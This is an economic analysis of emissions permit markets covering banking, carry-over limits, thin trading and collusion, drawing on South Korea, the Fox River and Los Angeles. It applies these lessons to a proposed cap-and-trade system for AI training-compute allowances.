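Over the whole period, the four companies would have to buy many permits, so they had no reason to push the price up. They looked like hoarders in 1999, when they held almost half of the market's surplus, but from 2000 they emitted about 50% more each year than their new permits covered.

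By the end of 2000, American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million permits and Southern Company about 1.5 million. These sales suggest that the two companies were not trying to hold the permit price down. In the theory, a large buyer that is manipulating the price never sells, because selling would bring forward the date when the bank of saved permits runs out. Ellerman and Montero also found in 2007 that total emissions from 1995 to 2003 stayed fairly close to a simulated competitive path. A powerful seller would have made firms use up the bank more slowly.

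Liski and Montero stress that they didn't formally test for market power. That would have required comparing prices with marginal abatement costs, for which they had no reliable estimates. Their conclusion depends on a theory in which firms know the future cap and can see each other's holdings. It also depends on the projections. A sizeable error in these wouldn't eliminate the group's shortfall, but Southern Company's shortfall is only about 3% of its permits. They considered only attempts to profit from the permit price, so their results can't rule out that a company withheld permits from a rival electricity producer.

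### South Korea's reluctant sellers

South Korea launched its carbon market in 2015 and gave companies nearly all their permits free. Companies with surplus permits often kept them, even though the market as a whole had enough. The permit price rose from about 8,700 won in January 2015 to 40,900 won (about €31) in December 2019.

Companies seem to have hoarded permits mainly for reasons other than market power. Umweltbundesamt (2021), the German environment agency, reports that they expected prices to rise and were wary of trading. In a government survey, only 8% of respondents were willing to trade for profit, and the rest preferred to trade as little as possible. Power companies were the biggest source of demand, and they had little reason to resist high prices because they received compensation for their net permit costs.

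In April 2017, the government first tried to get companies to sell more permits by limiting how many each could carry over from the 2015–17 phase to the next. Companies sold more, and the price fell from a peak of 26,500 won in February to about 21,500 won in the summer. A looser limit on borrowing permits from future years probably helped too.

In May 2019, the government went further and limited how many permits a company could carry over based on its net sales, meaning the number it had sold minus the number it had bought. The limit was three times net sales for 2018 permits and twice net sales for 2019 permits. Large companies could always carry over at least 75,000 permits in the first year and 50,000 in the second, and smaller ones had lower minimums. After complaints, the government exempted 2018 permits that companies had bought before the change.

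If a company may carry over k permits for each one it sells, it must sell 1/(k + 1) of its surplus to save the rest. It must sell a quarter of its surplus if k is three, and half if k is one.

The government also appointed two state-owned banks as market makers, which regularly offer both to buy and to sell permits. They started in June 2019 and could draw on a reserve of 5 million permits. Experts interviewed for the German report said the banks had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. But the banks accounted for only 0.5% of sales of 2018 permits, too little to solve the underlying problem. Trading volumes were still low in February 2025, even though there were more market makers by then, according to S&P Global's *South Korea expands ETS to enhance market effectiveness*.

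The 2019 limit lowered the price only briefly. Companies sold permits in anticipation of the rule, and the price fell from 29,300 won in early May to 25,500 won the day before the public hearing. It then climbed to its December record. A 2020 event study by Yu and a colleague likewise found a temporary fall and no change in the long-run trend.

Yu and Lee (2023), in *Nonlinear Optimization Analysis of the Carryover Policy in the 2nd Compliance Period*, simulated the market because a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the limit. Their model has one group of companies with surplus permits and another that is short. In the simulation, the limit lowered both the price and abatement while it was in force, because companies had less reason to cut emissions when they couldn't save the permits this freed. Abatement later caught up, and Yu and Lee warn that the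 price could rebound above its original level. They chose the cost figures to match past prices and assumed that companies knew about the limit years in advance, so the simulation is better evidence of how the limit works than of how large its effects are.

In 2020, the pandemic and lower emissions from power stations moved the market into surplus. The government still kept the sales condition and made it stricter. Companies could carry over up to twice their net sales in 2021 and 2022, and the government planned to lower the limit to the amount of their net sales in 2023. The price fell below 10,000 won, and the government set temporary price floors in 2021 and 2023.

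In *Approaches to enhance the market functionality of the K-ETS*, a report for the state-funded Korea Development Institute, Yoon identified the carry-over limit as the main reason for the fall. The Korean Chamber of Commerce and Industry agreed that companies were rushing to sell permits they feared would expire, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Stabilize the Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading Market*.

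There was also a real surplus. Emissions in 2021–25 came to 2.80 billion tonnes, according to 박 (2026), in *배출권거래제 5년간 온실가스 9% 줄었지만… 감축분 64%는 발전5사*, while the annual caps added up to 2.88 billion. The two explanations are compatible. With unrestricted banking, companies could have saved the surplus for the much tighter cap that starts in 2026, which would have supported the price, but the limit largely prevented this.

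The government has since reversed course, announcing in September 2023 that it would ease the limit for 2023–25 permits to three times net sales, according to Argus Media's *South Korea to review emissions market regulations* (2023). The International Carbon Action Partnership's *Korea Emissions Trading System (K-ETS)* instead gives a multiple of one for 2023 and 2024, and five for 2025. For 2026, companies with a surplus can carry over six times their net sales, so they have to sell only a seventh of their surplus to save the rest. The multiple rises by one each year to ten in 2030. The condition doesn't apply to companies that are short of permits.

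The 2026 rules also include a reserve of 85 million permits to stabilise the market. Companies can now trade through securities firms (Eco-Business, *South Korea opens carbon trading to securities firms in major market overhaul*). Prices rose by almost 50% in 2026 as companies prepared for the tighter cap, according to Eco-Business' *South Korea carbon prices jump nearly 50 per cent*. 김 (2026) reported in *기획처, 배출권시장 변동성 대응 점검…거래 유동성 높인다* that by August the government was reviewing the risk of greater volatility. The cap, the carry-over rule and access to the market all changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from the price rise how much effect any one of them had.

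### Why developers might save compute allowances

Improving algorithms would give developers another reason to think about timing. An allowance that covers a fixed number of raw operations will support more useful training next year than it does today, though it won't necessarily be worth more.

Suppose each operation does A times as much useful work as it did when the regulator set the cap. A developer that uses x operations has Ax units of effective compute. If these are worth V(Ax), one more operation is worth

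A × V′(Ax).

Progress raises A, but it also gives the developer more effective compute, which lowers the value of each further unit, V′. If V′ is proportional to 1/(Ax)^η, doubling A while x stays the same multiplies the value of one more operation by 2^(1 − η). That value rises by 41% if η = 0.5 and doesn't change if η = 1.

On Bornstein and Bedi's curve, η equals 1 + k, so algorithmic progress makes an extra operation slightly less valuable to a developer that values compute only by how far it reduces the model's loss. If the interest rate is 10% and algorithms become twice as good every year, this progress would give a price-taking developer a reason to save allowances only if η were below about 0.86. A tightening cap would strengthen the case for saving, and a race to release the next model would weaken it.

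Uncertainty could lead developers to save allowances even if they expected those allowances to lose value. A developer may not know how many allowances the next auction will offer, whether a competitor will sell, how large its next run will be or, under Christoph's proposal, what safety rating it will get.

Suppose keeping a spare allowance for a year costs $2 million, and being one short costs $20 million because it delays a run. The developer should keep adding spares until the chance of needing the last one falls to 10%. If it could always buy a missing allowance quickly for an extra $4 million, it would stop at 50%. When allowances are hard to buy, developers therefore have a reason to hold more, which leaves fewer for sale and makes buying even harder. Something similar probably happened in South Korea.

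A developer could also save allowances to push up the price. By Liski and Montero's reasoning, a fast-growing developer with a temporary surplus would be unlikely to do this, since it will need the allowances itself. A developer that had fallen behind but still received a large free allocation would be more likely to do it.

The reassuring result about large buyers may not carry over to compute, because it depends on many small holders who can wait for the price to rise. If only a few developers hold allowances, the buyer would probably bargain with them, and either side might do well.

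### What saved allowances do to a cap on risk

Withholding permits changes when firms use them, but it doesn't reduce the total number used if firms eventually use the whole bank. In Montero's example, emissions start 6% lower with a sole seller than in a competitive market. They rise above the competitive level after about four and a half years and are 10% above it by year eight.

Delaying carbon dioxide emissions by a few years makes little difference because the gas stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. Delaying AI training could matter a lot. Suppose a regulator issues 100 allowances a year, developers save 20 in each of the first two years, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. Effective compute is the number of operations that first-year algorithms would need to get the same result.

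| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations without saving | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Operations with saving | 80 | 80 | 140 | 300 |
| Effective compute without saving | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Effective compute with saving | 80 | 160 | 560 | 800 |

The developers stay within the three-year cap on operations, but they do 40% more effective training in the third year and 14% more overall. If one developer held all the saved allowances, it could use them all for a single training run much larger than the regulator had expected.

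The effect on risk depends on what the cap is for. If the danger comes from the most capable model, a late burst of training is worse than steady use. If safety research and evaluation improve quickly, some delay could help, and the lower use in the first two years is itself valuable. A regulator that mainly feared sudden jumps could also limit how many allowances, including saved ones, developers use in any one year. That limit would weaken the main economic benefit of banking, which is to smooth costs.

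### Expiry dates and carry-over limits

If allowances expire at the end of the year, developers can't stockpile them for a later burst of training. Any allowance that a developer withholds until it expires is lost, so withholding permanently reduces training. A regulator concerned only with risk might welcome this reduction, but a developer could still withhold allowances to hold back a competitor. Expiry also doesn't stop a large seller from withholding allowances within the year.

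Expiry could also help large buyers, who have little power in Liski and Montero's model because sellers can wait. Sellers cannot wait past an expiry date, so a buyer that knows a small holder's allowances are about to lapse can make a low offer in the last week. If allowances expire every year, the market is again close to Hahn's one-period model, in which a large buyer can hold the price down.

Another problem is the rush to use allowances before they lapse. Suppose a developer could do extra training that is worth $4 million and needs $3 million of computing and one allowance. If it could save the allowance and expected it to be worth $5 million next year after interest, it wouldn't do the training. If the allowance is about to expire and nobody wants to buy it, the developer would do the training for a $1 million profit. Expiry would increase low-value training, and many runs might reach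 safety evaluators at the same time. The regulator could spread out the rush by issuing allowances every quarter, each valid for a year.

A carry-over limit like South Korea's is a compromise that lets firms save permits but makes them sell some first. China has had a similar rule since 2024, which lets power companies bank 10,000 tonnes plus 1.5 times their net sales, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*. Such a rule could be useful if developers refused to sell to competitors. But it would put permits into use sooner, which might increase training in the short run. If there were only one or two possible buyers, they could wait for the deadline and pay very little. Developers with real reasons for caution would also lose part of their reserve.

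The regulator could instead shrink saved allowances at the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become twice as good each year, a saved allowance would lose half its operations each year. In the example above, the 40 saved allowances would cover 15 units of training in the third year. Total effective compute would be 700, the same as without saving, though the third year's would still be 15% above normal. The regulator would have to estimate the rate of progress, and developers would have a reason to dispute its estimate.

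The regulator would do well to announce its rule early and keep it, whichever rule it chose. Umweltbundesamt suggests that South Korea's frequent changes to its carry-over and borrowing rules made some companies more cautious about trading. A developer that expects the rules to change has another reason to hold spare allowances.

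## Thin trading and what prices reveal

Firms that keep spare permits as a precaution leave fewer for sale, and a market with few sales produces few prices. Firms and regulators then know less about what a permit is worth, even if nobody is trying to move the price.

### How trading reveals what a permit is worth

If a factory buys a permit for $50, the permit is worth at least $50 to the factory and at most $50 to the seller. On a busy exchange, many such trades every day narrow down what permits are worth, a process called price discovery. An engineer can then compare the price with the cost of new equipment without knowing anything about other firms, and the regulator can see roughly what the last tonne of emissions cuts costs.

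In a thin market, the best offer to buy might be $35 and the best offer to sell $65. A permit could be worth anything in between, and a firm that buys one and then has to resell it loses $30.

The last recorded price also goes stale. Suppose a permit's value typically moves by 10% a month, in an unpredictable direction. The gap between the last price and the current value grows with the square root of time, so after four months without a trade the last price is typically off by 20%.

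Averaging several privately negotiated prices gives a more accurate estimate of a permit's value. If each price typically differs from that value by 20%, the average of four typically differs by about 10%. But if firms trade once every two months, the oldest of the four prices is at least six months old.

Trades of different sizes are also hard to compare. A firm selling 5,000 permits may have to accept $40 per permit because only one buyer wants so many, while a firm that needs ten permits to avoid a penalty may pay $70 each. Neither price is a good guide to what the next 1,000 permits would cost.

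Poor price information can be expensive. Equipment that costs $50 million and saves a million permits breaks even at $50 a permit. If the price could be anywhere from $35 to $65, a company considering the equipment may well put off the decision. A regulator that releases extra permits whenever the price passes a set level could release them because of one unusual trade.

### Why two firms may fail to agree

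Private bargaining also prevents some worthwhile trades. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what a permit is worth to themselves, when either might value it more. They proved that without an outside subsidy, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the permit more.

Both the buyer and the seller gain by misstating their values. To make the buyer honest, the procedure has to charge it the lowest value it could have stated and still got the permit, which is the seller's value. For the same reason, the seller has to receive the buyer's value. If a permit is worth $6 million to the buyer and $4 million to the seller, the buyer pays $4 million, the seller receives $6 million, and someone else has to supply the missing $2 million. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure avoids the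 need for a subsidy.

In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium,

the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12, and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

They trade only if the offer is at least as high as the asking price, which means that

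v − c ≥ 1/4.

No other unsubsidised procedure achieves larger average gains in this example. To see how much is lost, let d = v − c be the gain from a trade. Its probability density is 1 − d for d between 0 and 1, so the average gains are

∫ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6 if every worthwhile trade takes place (d from 0 to 1), and

∫ d(1 − d) dd = 9/64 if only those with d of at least 1/4 do.

Bargaining captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. The share is this high even though 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, because those trades are the least valuable.

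A successful trade doesn't reveal much about what a permit is worth to each side. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the midpoint price is (v + c)/3 + 1/6, where v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's. If the values run from zero to $10 million, a trade at $5 million shows that the two values add up to $10 million and that the buyer's is at least $2.5 million higher. The permit could be worth anything from $6.25 million to $10 million to the buyer. A failed negotiation usually leaves no public record.

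The problem disappears if both sides know that the buyer's value is above $6 million and the seller's is below $5 million, because they can agree on a price between $5 million and $6 million. It also shrinks as more traders join, much as in the schedule model with five developers.

### One trade on the Fox River

In the early 1980s, Wisconsin let paper mills and municipal wastewater plants on the Fox River trade the right to discharge pollution. The gains were expected to be large, but Montero notes that only one trade is on record, between a wastewater plant and a paper mill.

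One explanation is that there were too few firms. In a 1989 review, Hahn noted that the state divided the river into clusters of only six or seven dischargers. But the rules also restricted trading. Buyers had to show that they needed the extra rights, which ruled out trades that merely saved money. The rights were uncertain too, because permits lasted five years and nobody knew how a trade would affect their renewal.

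A single trade can't show which explanation matters most, but bargaining problems alone seem unlikely to have prevented nearly all trading, since more than half of the worthwhile trades go ahead in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example. The rules and the uncertain rights probably prevented much of it, so the Fox River is weak evidence that a small market can't work.

### Hundreds of participants in Los Angeles

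The Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxide permits, known as RECLAIM, had far more participants. It opened in 1994 with 390 and still had 364 when Kolstad and Wolak (2003) studied it in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*. Each permit covered one pound of emissions in a particular year. Firms negotiated trades directly or through one of two main brokers.

Until 1999, the regulator issued more permits than firms needed, but it reduced the supply every year. A permit for 2000 cost $2.25 on average in 1999, $21.11 in 2000 and $23.19 in 2001. Trades became more frequent but much smaller. The average trade fell from 134,000 permits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001. Prices for the same permits also varied far more from one trade to the next. Kolstad and Wolak describe the market as extremely thin and argue that if any firm had tried to sell a large part of its allocation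 in 2000, the price would have fallen back to its earlier level.

They suspect that some electricity companies were happy to pay high prices for permits. California's wholesale electricity market paid all generators the price of the most expensive accepted bid. A company could use an expensive permit to justify a high bid from a plant in Los Angeles, then earn the higher electricity price at its plants elsewhere, which needed no permits.

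Suppose a plant emits two pounds per megawatt-hour. Paying $25 for a permit instead of $20 adds $10 per megawatt-hour to the plant's apparent costs. The company pays an extra $59,500 for 11,900 permits. If its bid raises the electricity price by $10 and its other plants sell 1,000 megawatt-hours an hour, it recovers the money in about six hours.

In Hintermann's account of the EU market, a firm had to raise the price of all permits to profit in this way. In Los Angeles, each trade had its own price, so a firm only had to raise the price on its own receipts. It didn't need to be a large trader, and it had good reason to buy in small quantities.

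Kolstad and Wolak tested their suspicion in three ways, beginning with data on 1,792 permit purchases. Electricity companies with plants both inside and outside the district paid 21–27% more than other buyers for 2000 permits and 25–30% more for 2001 permits, but no more for 1997–99 permits. The lower figure in each range adjusts for the calendar year of the purchase. But prices rose steeply during 2000, so companies that bought late that year could have paid more for that reason alone.

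The second test compared the hourly output of 92 generating units with a simulation of a competitive market in which permits were a real cost. Expensive permits should have made units in the district run less. But between 1998 and 2000, actual output minus simulated output rose by about 67 megawatt-hours an hour more at district units whose owners also had plants outside the district than at other companies' units. The figure for the same owners' units outside the district was 47, so much of the change may have had nothing to do with permits. Kolstad and Wolak also acknowledge that some units may have had to run because the power lines couldn't bring in enough electricity from elsewhere.

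For the third test, they inferred five companies' marginal costs from bids in the summers of 1998 to 2000. A company that maximises its profit sets its mark-up according to how sensitive demand for its electricity is to the price:

(P − MC)/P = −1/ε, so MC = P(1 + 1/ε).

Here P is the electricity price, MC the company's marginal cost and ε the elasticity of the demand left for the company after its competitors' bids. With a price of $100 and an elasticity of −5, for example, the implied marginal cost is $80. If the companies treated fuel and permits as real costs, an extra dollar of either should have raised the implied marginal cost by a dollar. The results for fuel were consistent with this, but an extra dollar of permit costs raised the implied marginal cost by significantly less. Kolstad and Wolak conclude that the companies didn't treat permit prices as a full cost of production.

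A thin market could produce the same result without manipulation. If a company couldn't have sold many permits at the recorded price, it gave up less than that price by using one. The test also relied on monthly average permit prices, which are a poor measure of any one company's cost when prices vary so much between trades.

Montero offers another innocent explanation. The electricity companies were in a hurry to sell power at high prices, so they may have bargained less hard for permits than other buyers. Montero finds this hard to reconcile with the result on bidding, but also asks how a company could have justified always paying prices near the top of the range.

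Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive". The first test is probably the most persuasive, because the premium appears only for years when permits were scarce enough to justify a high bid. They recommend periodic anonymous trading at a single market-clearing price, which would prevent a buyer from choosing to pay more than others.

The market was thin despite its 364 participants, whether or not the companies manipulated prices. A regulator would learn less from the number of participants than from how often firms trade the same kind of permit, how much they trade and how widely prices vary.

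### A few block trades of compute

A market for training-compute allowances could be much thinner. Five developers form only ten possible pairs, and each pair might trade a large block once a year or not at all. The prices would reflect differences in quantity, delivery date and urgency.

Prices might also reflect rivalry more than the value of training. In the earlier example of a leader with ten spare allowances, the leader and its rival could agree on $165 million, or $16.5 million per allowance. The leader had no use for the allowances and was charging for the competition it would face, but a regulator might take the price as a sign that the cap was very tight.

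Developers would also have reason to avoid open trading because their orders could reveal their plans. A developer that asks for 40,000 allowances by March gives its rivals a good idea of how large its next run will be and when it will start. They could bring forward their own releases or demand a higher price for allowances. The developer might split its order, negotiate privately or keep a larger reserve so that it never has to buy. All of these would make public prices less informative.

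Anonymous bids would help, but less than in Los Angeles. With five developers, a seller has only four possible buyers to consider, and news about their data centres might rule some of them out. Rules that required developers to publish their trades could make bidders even easier to identify.

### Chip rental prices as a reference

There is also no single price for renting AI chips that regulators could use as a substitute. In a snapshot from June 2026, *Spotlight* (2026) gives an average of $10.08 an hour for an Nvidia H100 rented on standard terms from three large cloud companies. The average was $2.87 on spot terms, which are usually cheaper because the provider can take the chip back at short notice.

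Many buyers of compute still learn the price by asking a seller. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) describes an AI company's chief operating officer calling Amazon or CoreWeave for a quote, which makes it hard to shop around.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, raises similar concerns in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). It says that compute prices form mainly in opaque private deals and that dominant participants may have considerable pricing power. Some published price series rely partly on rates that providers post, and the CFTC asks what would stop a provider from moving an index by changing its posted rate or by declining to trade while the index is being calculated. As in Los Angeles, a small transaction could affect a much larger sum elsewhere.

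Exchanges are trying to create a better reference price by listing futures, contracts that fix a price for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes contracts on rental indexes for the H100 and the newer B200, up to 36 months ahead. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for about a month, and settles in cash. A developer fixing the cost of 100,000 chips for three months would need 300,000 contracts, so it could easily be a large trader in the futures market too.

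Silicon Data, which is backed by the trading firm DRW, provides the indexes (CME Group, 2026). This could create a conflict of interest if DRW traded the contracts. Intercontinental Exchange plans rival futures with another index provider, Ornn (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, 2026). *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes a wider contest among new benchmark providers, so the market hasn't yet settled on one index.

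CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, but the CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). CME objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). By late October, the CFTC had more than 100 responses to its consultation, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

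### Why chips and permission have different prices

A developer pays for both the chips and the allowance, so under a binding cap the allowance price is the value of one more unit of compute minus the chip rent. Even a perfect index of chip rents couldn't be used on its own to work out what an allowance is worth.

In the table, one allowance covers one chip-hour of training. The cap applies only to training, and other uses of chips determine the rent. All figures are invented.

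| | Value of one more chip-hour of training | Chip rent | Allowance price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $3 | $7 |
| Training becomes more valuable | $14 | $3 | $11 |
| Chips become cheaper | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| Regulator raises the cap | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Cap no longer binds | $3 | $3 | $0 |

The allowance price can rise or fall by several dollars while the chip rent stays the same. When chips become cheaper, the rent falls and the allowance price rises, because the cap fixes the amount of training and developers can pay more for allowances. A strict cap could also lower rents by reducing demand for chips. A regulator that relied on rents might then think compute was plentiful just when allowances were scarcest.

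The two prices also behave differently over time. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that unused chip time can't be stored. Traders therefore can't link this year's rent to next year's by buying chip time now and selling it later, as they can with bankable permits.

A reliable rent index would still help a regulator interpret allowance prices, provided the allowance prices were also reliable. If the allowance price rose by $1 while rents fell by $1, cheaper chips would be a likely explanation, and the regulator would have less reason to suspect hoarding.

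### Dealers and speculators

Financial firms could make the allowance market thicker. A dealer could buy allowances when one developer wanted to sell and hold them until another wanted to buy. It could also keep the buyer's name secret. Since it would have no AI models of its own to protect, it would have less reason than a rival developer to refuse a sale.

Salmon argues in an essay that hedge funds and other speculators are crucial to a liquid compute market. The essay relies heavily on executives at OneChronos and Auctionomics, which are building such a market and stand to gain from it. The general argument is sound, but it may not apply well to allowances, because a dealer loses money when its customers know more than it does.

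Suppose an allowance is equally likely to be worth $8 million or $12 million, and a share *m* of traders know which. They buy if it's worth $12 million and sell if it's worth $8 million. The other traders buy or sell at random. When someone buys, the chance that the allowance is worth $12 million rises to (1 + m)/2, so a dealer that only wants to break even has to charge

12 × (1 + m)/2 + 8 × (1 − m)/2 = 10 + 2m.

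By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay a seller only 10 − 2m. The gap between the two prices is $0.4 million if a tenth of traders are informed and $3.2 million if 80% are, in which case many developers would rather not trade. Frontier developers know far more than a dealer about their own training results and plans, so the gap could be wide. South Korea's state-backed market makers narrowed the gap between offers but accounted for very little of the trading.

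A dealer could also become another large holder. Suppose allowances expire at the end of the year, and the price in millions of dollars is 20 − 0.5x when a dealer sells x of them. The dealer earns the most revenue by selling 20 allowances, so it sells all of them if it has only 15. If it has 30, it sells 20 for $10 million each and lets ten expire, because selling all 30 would lower the price to $5 million. If it could save allowances for later years, it might hold some back even with a smaller stock.

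This suggests that several small dealers would be safer than one big one. But each would need enough money and allowances to handle a developer's block trades, and a market with only a few trades a year might not support several.

Futures on the allowances themselves could provide a public price without requiring speculators to hold any allowances. They could also weaken a large seller's reason to withhold. In the earlier example of Hahn's model, a seller that starts with both permits sells 2/3 of a permit. If it has already sold *f* permits at a fixed price for later delivery, a fall in the market price no longer reduces its revenue on those. The condition for its total sales, x, becomes

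2 − x − (x − f) = x, so x = (2 + f)/3.

A seller that has already sold half a permit in this way sells 5/6 of a permit in total, and one that has already sold a whole permit sells the efficient amount.

A lone seller gains nothing by committing itself like this. When there are several sellers, each can win sales from the others by selling early, so they compete harder. Montero cites this result from Allaz and Vila's 1993 work on forward markets. However, Montero also cites a 2006 finding by Liski and Montero that forward trading can make collusion easier when the same few large firms deal with each other repeatedly, as frontier developers would.

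## Collusion among a few permit holders

The large traders described so far mostly act alone, even when several share a market. If they act together, they can move the price further, and they may be able to coordinate without communicating.

Firms collude explicitly when they communicate and agree on what each will do. They can also collude tacitly, each holding back from competing because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it doesn't. Both kinds of collusion can have the same effect on prices, but American antitrust law generally forbids only the agreement.

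*Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) describes Austria's 2000 auction of mobile-phone frequencies, in which six companies competed for 12 blocks. Telekom Austria announced beforehand that it would be satisfied with two blocks if its rivals behaved similarly, but would bid for a third if one of them bid for a third. Bidding stopped after a couple of rounds, and each company got two blocks.

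Permit holders could collude as sellers, as buyers or as producers of something else.

| Colluding group | What its members do | Who loses | Effect on total permit use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Hold back permits to raise the price or shut out other firms | Firms that need permits, and their customers | Lower if the permits go unused |
| Buyers | Bid for fewer permits or offer less for them | The public, through lower auction revenue | None if the auction still sells every permit |
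| Producers | Use permits to limit output | Their customers | Usually lower |

### When colluding pays better than cheating

Courts don't enforce cartel agreements, so even an explicit cartel lasts only if its members would rather stay in it than cheat. The standard model has *n* identical sellers, each with enough spare permits to supply every buyer. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a combined profit of π each time they trade, and each seller gets π/n.

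A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all the sales and earns almost π, but only once. The others then compete forever, which drives the price down to what the permits are worth to the sellers and leaves them with no profit.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar received the next time the firms trade. For each seller, colluding for ever is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)).

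Colluding pays if this is at least π, the gain from cheating:

1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit and has more to gain by taking the rest. Less frequent trading also makes it harder, because the punishment for cheating comes later and matters less. The table shows the largest number of sellers that could sustain collusion at an interest rate of 10%.

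| Time between trades | Discount factor | Largest number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.976 | 42 |
| 1 year | 0.909 | 11 |
| 2 years | 0.826 | 5 |
| 3 years | 0.751 | 4 |
| 5 years | 0.621 | 2 |

Sellers who meet this condition could sustain collusion, but they might still compete, because competing is also a stable outcome. Talking helps them agree on a price and on each seller's share, which is much of the difference between explicit and tacit collusion.

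### Why real collusion is harder, and sometimes easier

The model assumes that the market never changes, which is a poor description of AI. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new training method, a newcomer or a rule change ends the collusion, the discount factor with annual trading falls to 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The largest possible cartel then shrinks from eleven sellers to five. With a 30% chance, it shrinks to two.

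Hidden trades have a similar effect. If the other firms take two years to notice that a seller is cheating, the seller earns the whole group's profit in both years before they retaliate. The condition for collusion is then the same as if the firms traded only every two years, so the limit is again five firms.

Unequal firms also find it harder to agree. With annual trading, a member needs at least 1 − δ, or about 9%, of the cartel's profit to prefer colluding. SpaceXAI has about 10% of the five leading developers' compute, so dividing the profit in proportion to compute would give it barely enough.

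A single large gain can end an agreement that would otherwise last. If an agreement to bid low saves a developer $100 million a year, the savings from next year onwards are worth $1 billion today. The developer will break the agreement if extra allowances now are worth more than that to it, for example because they would let it release a much better model before its rivals. This is probably the strongest force against collusion in a race between AI developers.

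One of the model's assumptions makes collusion look harder than it may be. A permit holder can't supply the whole market if it has only a few permits. Suppose five sellers have 20 spare permits each and agree to sell ten. A cheater can double its profit by selling all 20, but can't multiply it by five. The others can't punish it as severely either, because they also have only 20 permits each. If retaliation halves everyone's profit, colluding pays when

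1 ≥ 2(1 − δ) + δ/2, so δ ≥ 2/3.

Five sellers in the standard model need a discount factor of 0.8. Here, trading every four years would be often enough.

The regulator's rules can also help firms collude. A public registry may reveal within days that a firm has broken the agreement, and quarterly auctions give the other firms four chances a year to retaliate.

### Sellers who hold back together

Montero adds that sellers with banked permits can sustain the monopoly price only if they expect the cartel to continue after the bank runs out. If each firm's new permits will match its efficient use from then on, the cartel will have no further profits, and sellers will lose nothing by cheating just before the bank is empty. Each seller would expect the others to do this and would cheat earlier, so the agreement would unravel back to its first day. It would also unravel if the cost of some clean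 technology will fix the long-run price.

In Montero's earlier example, a single seller with a stock of five permits raises the opening price by 55%. Two sellers who split the stock couldn't sustain that price by threatening each other, because both sides of that market receive their efficient number of permits every year. Each seller would still have some reason to hold back permits on its own.

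In a market for compute permits, a developer may care most about excluding a newcomer. Suppose the newcomer would pay $120 million for some spare allowances, and delaying it is worth $50 million to each of four established developers. A developer acting alone would sell, because $120 million is more than the $50 million it would gain from the delay. But the four together would gain $200 million, so they would all do better to agree not to sell and to compensate whoever holds the allowances.

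### Buyers who agree to bid low

If the government auctions every allowance, all the developers start as buyers. Suppose competitive bidding for 100 allowances would produce a price of $10 million each, and the reserve price, the lowest the government will accept, is $2 million. If the developers colluded perfectly, they would pay only the reserve price, and the public would lose $800 million in revenue. The government would still sell 100 allowances, so developers could do no more training than before.

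Under collusion, the permits might still go to the firms that value them most. Montero describes a cartel in which one member bids for the whole group, the others submit empty bids, and the members then trade among themselves. In Montero's example, where every bidder belongs to the cartel and the number of permits for sale is fixed, the group pays nothing and no efficiency is lost.

Bidders can coordinate through the bids themselves. In 1997, the American telecommunications regulator fined the phone company Mercury PCS $650,000 for ending its bids with digits that revealed its strategy to rivals. Such signals should work best with few bidders. *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) tests the theory that collusion in ascending auctions is a "low numbers" phenomenon.

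### An auction experiment with and without chat

Burtraw and colleagues tested how much the auction format matters, using 324 students at the University of Virginia. They compared three formats:

- In a uniform-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids and all winners pay the same price, here the highest losing bid.
- In a pay-as-bid auction, bidders also submit sealed bids, but each winner pays its own bid.
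- In a clock auction, the auctioneer announces a rising price, and bidders reply with the number of permits they want until demand no longer exceeds supply.

The experiment began simply, with twelve bidders competing for 60 permits in each of eight auctions. Their costs changed from one auction to the next, and they couldn't save or resell permits. Revenue was close to the competitive level and didn't differ significantly between auction formats.

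The experimenters then made the market more like a real one. Six bidders, whose costs stayed the same, competed for 30 permits in each of twelve auctions. They could save permits and trade them after each auction. Half of the bidders needed twice as many permits per unit of output as the others, just as coal plants emit about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas plants. Each auction format had six sessions without communication and six with an electronic chat room. Bidders could chat for two minutes before a sealed-bid auction, or for one minute at the start of a clock auction and 15 seconds before each later round.

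The table gives average prices, in experimental dollars, over all twelve auctions. The competitive price was $3.60 and the reserve price was $2. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how far bidders who could chat brought the price down from the competitive level towards the reserve.

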